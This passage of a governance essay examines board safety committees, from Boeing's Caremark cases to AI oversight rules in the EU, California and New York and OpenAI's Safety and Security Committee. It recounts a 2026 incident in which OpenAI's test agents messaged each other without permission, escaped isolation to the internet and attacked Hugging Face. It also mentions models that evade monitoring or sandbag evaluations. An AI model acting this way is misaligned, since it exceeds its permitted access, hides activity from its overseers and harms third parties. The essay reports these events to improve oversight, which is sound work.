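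The compliance reports also mentioned that the FAA had opened investigations and taken formal action against Boeing. According to a later plea agreement, which a federal court rejected for other reasons, the FAA had acted repeatedly since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removing parts. An unrecorded removal was part of what went wrong with the door plug. The shareholders couldn't show that directors knew what the FAA's actions were about. To find out, the committee would have had to ask, and it had ample opportunity to do so at its seven or eight meetings a year.

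### Why the second lawsuit failed

Boeing shareholders sued again. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes their argument that a company that misbehaves, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026.

The shareholders' complaint had 95 pages of supposed red flags, taken from routine reports to the board and its committees. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Many of the warnings concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic. Others, such as debris left inside aircraft, had no clear connection with the missing bolts. Zurn reasoned that management was already working on the stamping problem and had not told the directors that they needed to step in. She also rejected the claim that the board had knowingly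 set unsafe production targets, because Boeing had sometimes delayed production increases when problems arose.

Zurn was deciding whether the directors had acted in bad faith, not whether they had overseen safety well, so a committee can pass this test without making anyone safer. But as with PG&E's fires, the accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless.

Later improvements will be just as hard to attribute to the committee. According to Boeing's *Proxy Statement* for 2026, the FAA gave the company limited authority in 2025 to issue airworthiness certificates again, and Boeing increased 737 production. The committee also helps choose the safety goals that affect executives' bonuses, and its newest member, Bradley Tilden, once ran Alaska Airlines' parent company. But Boeing also has a new chief executive, has bought Spirit AeroSystems and has been under closer FAA supervision since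 the blowout. The proxy statement is also the company's own account to its shareholders.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve meetings?

Directors who know that shareholders may read the minutes have a reason to put safety on the agenda, ask for regular reports and follow up on them. Mentioning safety isn't enough. In 2021 Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value", to factory visits and to updates on FAA certification. Zurn gave these little weight because the board had been interested mainly in schedules and revenue. By reading the minutes, a court can therefore identify a committee that meets but does little about safety, which a researcher who only counts meetings would miss.

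Boeing's reforms are only weak evidence that lawsuits change boards. The board created its safety committee in August 2019, two months after *Marchand* but three months before the first shareholder complaint in the 737 MAX case. The crashes are the more obvious cause, although directors may also have had *Marchand* in mind. The settlement probably did more to make the reforms last than to prompt them. Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* still require three directors with relevant expertise.

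Researchers could test the effect more widely by comparing companies incorporated in Delaware with similar companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after June 2019. They could examine whether the Delaware companies were more likely to create safety committees and, more importantly, whether they then had fewer serious accidents. The comparison would understate the effect if boards of companies incorporated elsewhere also changed their behaviour because of *Marchand*.

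The main objection is that the law rewards paperwork. Weil Gotshal thought that, for litigation, the lesson about documenting oversight was perhaps even more important than the lesson about doing it. After the 2026 ruling, Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to record, at the time, how they dealt with the risks reported to them. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the firm that defended Boeing's directors, also stress the value of such records in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*.

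Good records can help a committee remember what management promised, and might have reminded BP's committee about the missing figures on leaks. But recording a concern is much easier than fixing the problem, and some boards may stop there, just as some banks may have created risk committees without giving them any power. Boeing's reports on stamping helped protect its directors even though the problem had not improved.

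The law may also discourage directors from asking questions. Boeing's directors had a better defence because nobody could show they knew what the FAA's actions were about. If they had asked, learned that the FAA kept finding fault with the way Boeing removed parts, and done nothing, the shareholders would have had a stronger case. A director who doubts that the board will act may therefore be legally safer not knowing, although one who asks and then acts faces little legal risk.

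The 2026 ruling reduces a different risk, that executives will make their reports vague because shareholders could later use frank ones against the board. Zurn refused to treat detailed reporting as evidence of disloyalty, so a committee can more safely ask for bad news. But the ruling also makes it harder to hold directors liable when they hear the same bad news year after year and accept management's assurance that it is working on the problem.

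## AI developers' boards: what is required, advised and in place

Delaware's courts usually examine a board's oversight after a disaster, but lawmakers have begun to set rules in advance for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's code of practice recommends that a board committee or similar body oversee safety risk, and in September 2026 six American companies promised to give that job to a board committee. Neither the code nor the promise sets how often the committee should meet. California doesn't require a committee, but developers there must show directors their employees' anonymous safety warnings at least once a quarter.

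California's law (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws) also defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do this by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

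### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Developers can fulfil these duties by following a code of practice or in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission could begin enforcing the duties in August 2026. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter's lead drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

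The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for risk among several people. The executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how well they do it and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board, or another independent body, whether the whole system is adequate.

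Oversight goes to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more "suitable independent bodies". A company that makes this and the other arrangements counts as having met the code's requirement on responsibilities. Small and medium-sized companies can assign oversight to a single director.

Unlike the Federal Reserve's rule for large banks, the European provision sets no number of meetings and requires no expertise, so a developer could add AI safety to the work of an already overloaded audit committee. The code forbids a developer from going ahead with a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable, but does not give the committee the power to stop a release. The company's own procedures determine who approves its safety framework and its reports on individual models.

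Separating the monitoring executive from product development may help directors more than the committee requirement does, because they can then question someone whose main job isn't to get the model released. But the code doesn't require this executive to report to the committee, whereas the chief risk officer of a large American bank must report to the bank's risk committee.

Developers that follow the code also assess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that the framework is inadequate. The assessment must record each time the company failed to follow its framework, and why. For smaller companies, the code suggests that the board might approve this assessment. A committee at a larger company would benefit from asking for it too, because a list of specific failures is harder to present as reassuring than a general progress report.

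### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it.

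The law may still require a company to maintain a committee that it chose to create. A large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer commits in its framework to monthly safety reviews by a board committee and the committee stops meeting, the state's attorney general could presumably sue. The law also bans materially misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework. Pike River's statement to investors about its dormant committee might well have broken such a rule.

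This gives companies a reason to describe their boards vaguely, because "the board receives regular updates" is much harder to violate than "the committee meets monthly". A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days.

The law most clearly benefits directors by requiring companies to pass on employees' warnings. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents must be able to report a serious danger anonymously within the company. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

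Unlike the warnings from BP's refineries, a warning sent this way doesn't have to go through several rounds of summarising. But the law guarantees the channel only to staff who work on these risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may not have access to it. Directors may also learn of a danger late, because the employee must get an update every month but the directors' papers go out quarterly. Someone who reports a danger the day after the papers go out could receive two or three updates before the directors see the report. The $1 million penalty does not apply to this part of the law, and the law does not require the directors to meet and discuss what they receive.

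New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment brought the act closer to California's law and that the act now defines large developers by revenue. Large developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the state attorney general can enforce some of their obligations, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

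The original bill would also have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Directors therefore lost a possible source of information that management didn't control. The department can still write regulations, and the law specifically allows it to consider further reporting requirements.

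### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and the board.

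Each company agreed to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee and receive reports", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

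As written, this design is better than the European one. It requires a board committee, whereas the European code would accept another independent body. The committee hears from outside evaluators as well as management, and it has to follow up. A duty to follow up might have led BP's committee to insist on the missing figures on leaks.

The clause does not say how often the committee should meet, what its members should know about AI, or whether it can delay a release. A company could "designate" its existing audit committee and change little else. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Companies may therefore choose evaluators and tests that suit them, although they have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The accord acknowledges that turning these steps into law may make sense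 as the technology develops.

### What directors hear and what governments hear

A developer can send its reports to a government on time while its directors learn very little, so the table separates reports to governments from reports to directors. The description of New York's quarterly summaries comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

| Report | Source of the requirement | Who receives it | When |
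|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' anonymous warnings and the company's responses | California | Officers and directors | At least quarterly |
| Findings of safety teams, auditors and evaluators | White House accord (voluntary) | Independent board committee | No interval set |
| Assurance that risk management is adequate | EU code (optional) | Board or another independent body | No interval set |
| Summaries of risk from internal use of models | California | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
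| Summaries of risk from internal use of models | New York | Department of Financial Services | Every three months |
| Updated reports on the most capable models | EU code (optional) | EU's AI Office | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Critical safety incidents | California | State Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model | EU code (optional) | EU's AI Office | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement |

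Unlike most reports to governments, most reports to directors have no deadline. A committee can easily get regular reports by asking for copies of the government ones. Management already has to write the quarterly summary for California, and the company risks a penalty if it makes materially false statements there about catastrophic risk. Sharing the summary with directors would take almost no extra work, though lawyers may have removed some of the detail.

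Deadlines for reporting incidents could also serve as triggers for telling the board. A company that follows the EU code must tell the AI Office about a serious breach within five days. Without a trigger, its directors might not hear about the breach until their next quarterly meeting. A simple remedy is to send the committee anything the company must report to a government, on the day it reports it.

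California's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to be the only trigger for alerting a board's risk committee. The committee should also hear about losses of control over a model, and thefts of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), that injure no one. The definition covers these events only if they lead to death or injury, so a committee that relied on it alone would usually hear too late. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which can count before anyone is hurt if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

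Outsiders will learn little from the Californian reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies. If AI developers had to publish their board committees' recommendations, as California's electricity companies must, researchers could see whether management acts on them.

### What experts recommended

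Support for board risk committees at AI companies predates all of these rules. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts in spring 2023 for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 experts to judge 50 possible practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one responded, about half of whom worked at such companies.

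Of the 37 people who responded to the optional statement about committees, 30 (81%) agreed that companies should have a permanent board committee to oversee risk management. Two disagreed, one was neutral and four didn't know. Agreement averaged 85% across all 50 practices, and reached 98% both for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for hiring outside auditors to examine models. None of the statements covered how often a committee should meet.

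Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of the statements encouraged agreement. It is easy to support a committee without knowing who will sit on it or what it can stop. They didn't ask people for their reasons, and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggest that future surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, who may have direct experience of safety committees.

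The researchers found no public sign that any AGI company had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. The experts therefore had no results from the industry to judge, and even unanimous agreement among them would not have shown that committees work. Congress also expected risk committees to make banks safer, but the studies of the law requiring them found no such effect.

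The survey is more useful as a record of how quickly the idea spread. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues noted that the risk management article in the draft AI Act did not explicitly mention any of these three arrangements. Two years later, the EU's code listed all three as examples of how to comply. OpenAI has since set up a board safety committee, and the accord commits five other companies to designating one.

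### Short warnings and unfamiliar measurements

Quarterly meetings are poorly suited to AI development. Suppose a test reveals a dangerous capability 21 days before a planned release, and executives need 10 days to prepare papers. In the simple model of meeting times, a quarterly committee meets after the papers are ready and before the release in only 12% of cases, and a monthly one in 37%. A committee that scheduled a meeting between the final tests and each release would always meet in time, even if the company released only two models a year and the committee met only twice. For this kind of decision, linking meetings to releases matters more than how often the committee meets.

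Some risks arise before any release. Employees may use a powerful model inside the company for months, during which it could attack other computer systems or help someone steal its weights. California and New York both require reports on internal use for this reason. A committee that meets only before releases would not oversee the model during this period.

The EU code offers a better basis for scheduling meetings. Developers must choose points during a model's development at which they will run quick tests, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing or when more people get access. A company could send the results to the committee whenever they cross a set threshold. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached so far, so the committee would know when to expect a difficult decision. Directors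 could also compare past estimates with what happened to learn how well management understands its own technology.

The figures are hard to interpret. Under the EU code, each developer defines its own risk levels, so a committee can't assume that a label means the same thing at another company. But developers can repeat some tests far more often than a refinery can. If, hypothetically, one model tried to enter a forbidden system in 30 of 10,000 trials and its successor did so in 60, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Such events would be frequent enough to give a meaningful rate, which is Hopkins's test.

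But the rate is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. The code's definition of deception covers a model detecting an evaluation and performing below its ability. A relief valve cannot detect a test, so an engineer who tests one properly can trust the result. Directors of an AI company need to ask how realistic the test was as well as what it found, and many capable directors from other industries would not think to ask about realism.

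Neither the EU's provision on committees nor the accord's requires members to have the expertise to ask that question. Expertise requirements like those for California's utilities and Boeing would make sense for AI developers, although the evidence from banks only suggests that expertise helps.

Older industries had some of the same gaps. Banks still have no standard rules for calculating value at risk, but their committees use it. The nuclear industry drafted its standard for review committees around 1970, when it had far less experience running reactors than now. AI developers therefore have no good reason to wait for perfect measurements before creating committees, and a committee that keeps asking for better measurements may help produce them.

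The comparison also suggests that committees alone will not be enough. Banks and nuclear plants also have government inspectors, and even with that help the reviewers at Davis-Besse missed corrosion that had probably been developing for many months. A committee at an AI developer may have only weeks to notice a problem. The outside evaluators promised in the accord could partly make up for the lack of government inspectors, provided they report directly to the committee before the company releases the model.

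## The record of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee for more than two years before the company signed the White House accord. The committee can halt a model's release, and its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. But in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked another company's computers after staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about those signs.

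### How the committee became independent

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024. Bret Taylor, who also chairs the board, led it, and the other directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Five technical leaders, including the heads of security and safety systems, also belonged to it, which made it partly a management committee. Its first task was to review the company's safety processes within 90 days, so some members were reviewing their own work.

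OpenAI changed the committee's membership in September 2024. According to its *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command and had joined the committee in June. The announcement listed no executives as members. According to Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024), Altman's departure seemed intended to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

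The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Executives would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on current and future models.

Removing Altman made the committee more independent, but research by Adams and colleagues suggests it may also have made him more selective about what he told its members. OpenAI partly made up for this by promising the committee regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, who may tell directors things a chief executive would leave out.

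### The agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, still controls the company, and the safety committee belongs to the foundation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and set conditions for not objecting to it. Those conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

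Under the agreements, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. On these subjects, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits.

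Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get. The committee's formal powers go well beyond anything in the EU code or the White House accord. But when OpenAI restructured, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

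Neither agreement specifies how often the committee must meet, although the California agreement requires senior company officials to be available to the attorney general every quarter and members of another nonprofit committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI's 2024 announcements don't give a meeting schedule either, so the committee could be meeting every week or only before major releases.

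OpenAI hasn't disclosed any staff for the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Altman said in court that it had lacked employees because its wealth was in shares it couldn't easily sell and because, until recently, it couldn't make grants (Daily Journal).

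This may explain why the nonprofit had nobody to give out grants, but it is a weaker explanation for a lack of committee staff. Under the California agreement, the company must lend the nonprofit the people and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. However, borrowed staff would still work for the company they were helping to oversee.

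### Who sits on it

The committee had four members in November 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). If they were the four that OpenAI named in 2024, all except Kolter also sit on the company's board. One of those four, D'Angelo, runs Quora, which *Not For Private Gain* describes as a major OpenAI customer. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each, but the training doesn't remove any commercial interest they have.

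In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to give the nonprofit a second director who is not also a director of the company, which the agreements required by late October 2026.

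Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals don't limit what he can do on the committee.

The committee includes a machine learning professor, a former head of Cyber Command and an alignment researcher. It has far more relevant expertise than JPMorgan's risk committee had in 2012 or Pike River's safety committee had in 2010, so it should be able to understand a serious warning if it receives one.

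### What Kolter told the court

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he answered under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused delays "many other times" by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

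Kolter's testimony is better evidence than most public statements about board committees, because he would know whether the committee had asked for a delay and could have faced prosecution for lying about it. It also shows that the committee changed what the company did, at least for a while, sometimes just by asking questions.

In his quoted testimony, Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Altman publicly postponed a model in July 2025 to allow more safety testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), but nothing public connects this with either formal request. Kolter's quoted testimony also did not include the number of releases the committee had reviewed. Two formal requests would suggest a demanding committee if it had reviewed five releases, but might suggest a lenient one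 if it had reviewed fifty.

Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept. The chairs of American banks' risk committees also reported little disagreement with management. Kolter spoke of *requesting* delays in court and in his interview with O'Brien, although the agreements let the committee *require* the company to act. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if the company refused a request shortly before an important launch.

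Kolter also had a reason to present the committee as effective, because evidence that a nonprofit committee could delay the company's products helped OpenAI's defence. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The court did not try to establish how safe OpenAI was, so the verdict is not a judgment on the committee's work. The judge told lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

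Former directors, including the AI safety researcher Helen Toner, testified at the same trial that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes (Courthouse News). Toner had left the board before the committee existed, so her testimony doesn't contradict Kolter's. But it shows that directors can be worried about safety for some time before the public hears of it.

A chair can testify only about the information he received. The transcript is dated 12 May 2026. OpenAI later said that some of its agents began exchanging messages without permission that day.

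### Sixty days before the attack

On 11 July 2026 OpenAI's agents began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the agents in tests meant to isolate them from each other and the outside world. Most of the dates in the table come from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's technical report and presentations by its researchers. The late May entry comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the 27 June alert.

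| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents started exchanging messages | A team noticed during May, but didn't understand the significance |
| Late May | Models in testing reached the open internet | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity | Responders, who linked it to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
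| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff, who repaired it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | Staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI realised for about a week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms the two disclosure dates. According to Tom's Hardware, ten days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI telling Hugging Face the truth about it.

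At least three groups of OpenAI staff therefore had some of the relevant information before the attack. The committee isn't in the table because there is no public record of what it knew. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that followed.

The committee may also have had few occasions to hear about them. OpenAI (2024) promised it briefings on major releases, and Kolter's testimony is also about releases. The agents were in internal tests, and nobody was asking to release them. The committee's authority covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could probably have stopped the tests. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the approval right, so outsiders can't be sure.

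### Would a scheduled meeting have helped?

The table uses the simple model of meeting times to calculate the chance that a meeting would have fallen between each warning and the attack. The calculation assumes that executives need no time to prepare papers.

| Warning | Days before the attack | Quarterly meetings | Monthly meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First messages, 12 May | 60 | 66% | 100% |
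| Alert, 27 June | 14 | 15% | 46% |
| Tests resumed, 7 July | 4 | 4% | 13% |

The first row overstates how useful scheduled meetings would have been. The team that noticed the messages in May didn't understand their significance, so it had no obvious reason to report them to directors. By 27 June the danger was easier to see, but a quarterly committee would probably not have met before the attack, and even a monthly one would more likely than not have met too late. If executives had needed ten days to prepare papers, the chance of a meeting between the alert and the attack that could have considered them would have fallen to 4% for a quarterly committee and 13% for a monthly one.

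A meeting in those two weeks would have helped only if someone had reported the alert. The responders had decided that the tests could continue, so they might well have considered the matter closed. If one report in five included the warning and the committee acted in time in half of those cases, as in the earlier example of poor reporting, monthly meetings would have given about a 5% chance of a useful intervention, and quarterly meetings less than 2%.

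An escalation trigger would have worked better, but only if it didn't depend on the responders' opinion of how serious the problem was. OpenAI's responders seem to have underestimated a warning, much as staff at Davis-Besse did. A rule to tell the committee about serious incidents would probably have failed on 27 June, because the people applying it didn't think the incident was serious enough to stop the tests.

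A better rule would name events that anyone can recognise. For example, it could require staff to call Kolter the same day if a model in testing reaches the internet without permission, or if agents that should be isolated are communicating. A call about the first event would have given the committee about six weeks to act before the attack. If the 27 June alert had gone to the committee automatically, and we again assume the committee would act half the time, the chance of a useful intervention would have been 50%, ten times as high as with monthly meetings and poor reporting.

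Such events may be common. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while." If a new one occurred every few days, part-time directors could not investigate them all.

A restart rule would produce fewer calls. Staff would need the committee's agreement before resuming a test they had stopped because of something the agents did. On 4 July the agents crashed a server, and OpenAI resumed its tests three days later. A phone call during those three days would have disrupted little, because the tests weren't running. Nakasone or Kolter might have asked what the agents had been doing when the server crashed and whether anything similar had happened before. An honest answer to the second question would have included the alert on 27 June.

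OpenAI has since said it is building an alert system that should notify its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of a severe incident. That is much faster than any committee could respond, and staff are the right people to call first. The company could easily add the committee's chair to the list for the most serious alerts.

### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI has been fairly open about its mistakes. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". In its technical report, published on 26 August, it acknowledged the missed warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the agents' behaviour back to more than two months before the attack and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

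The committee is a sensible choice to oversee the review because it doesn't report to the chief executive. But what the committee knew is also worth reviewing, and its members can't judge that impartially. BP dealt with a similar problem after the Texas City refinery explosion by paying for an outside panel, which criticised BP's board.

OpenAI also brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on the same day as the company's report. According to Fortune (2026), however, OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, the last week of a nine-week period. That scope makes sense for a study of how the agents worked together, but it excludes the decisions in May and June that matter most for judging the board.

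Not For Private Gain argues that the committee is not equipped for its job. All its members are part-time, it has no known staff, and nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also serve on the company's board. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research. He replied that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the nonprofit as an overseer, although Taylor was answering a narrower question about research.

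The critics also say OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, is out of date. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, and it doesn't mention the committee's power under the 2025 agreements to require safeguards. The framework would be a natural place for a rule on when staff must alert the committee.

These critics are hardly neutral. They campaigned against the restructuring, and OpenAI subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, during the Musk lawsuit. But they rate OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, and they call Kolter's testimony encouraging. In 2025 Calvin told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

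Their strongest point is that a few part-time directors need staff of their own to look for problems nobody has reported, such as agents passing messages in a test environment. Without staff, they can still review a release if someone sends them a good file about it. The missing information about the committee's role is weaker evidence, because the committee may have known nothing before the attack, or it may have known about the alert and agreed with the responders. If it did know, that would reflect worse on its judgement but better on the company's reporting.

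### The pauses that followed

OpenAI slowed its work on new models after the attack. On 18 August it said that many training and testing jobs involving its next model, Astra, would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. In September it shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, Reuters reported that month.

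The committee's part in these decisions is unclear. Not For Private Gain attributes the August pauses to the company and doesn't mention the committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* says only that "something inside OpenAI" stopped a model from being released. The committee could have demanded the pauses, or executives could have decided alone after a very public embarrassment. If executives acted alone, the pauses would show that the company can stop itself, but not that board oversight works.

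The reorganisation described by The Next Web could also affect the information the committee receives. OpenAI has moved specialists in biological and cyber risks out of a central team and into the teams that build its systems. This puts them closer to the engineers who can fix a problem, and The Next Web points out that a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. But the committee may now get its risk assessments from people who work for the managers whose models they are assessing. To avoid this, the EU code separates the executive who monitors risk from product development.

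OpenAI's first annual report on its mission may answer some of these questions. The California agreement requires the company to publish a report at least once a year. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, but it expected the first soon. It asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what resources it has and how it learned of safety incidents. The agreement requires only a public report showing progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could leave out these details and write mostly about grants.

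OpenAI could easily publish the number of meetings, which would show whether the committee is active. The date the committee first heard about the agents' messages would be more informative. If the directors heard before 11 July, they had a chance to intervene, and OpenAI could explain what they decided. If they heard after the attack, the company needs a faster way to tell them.
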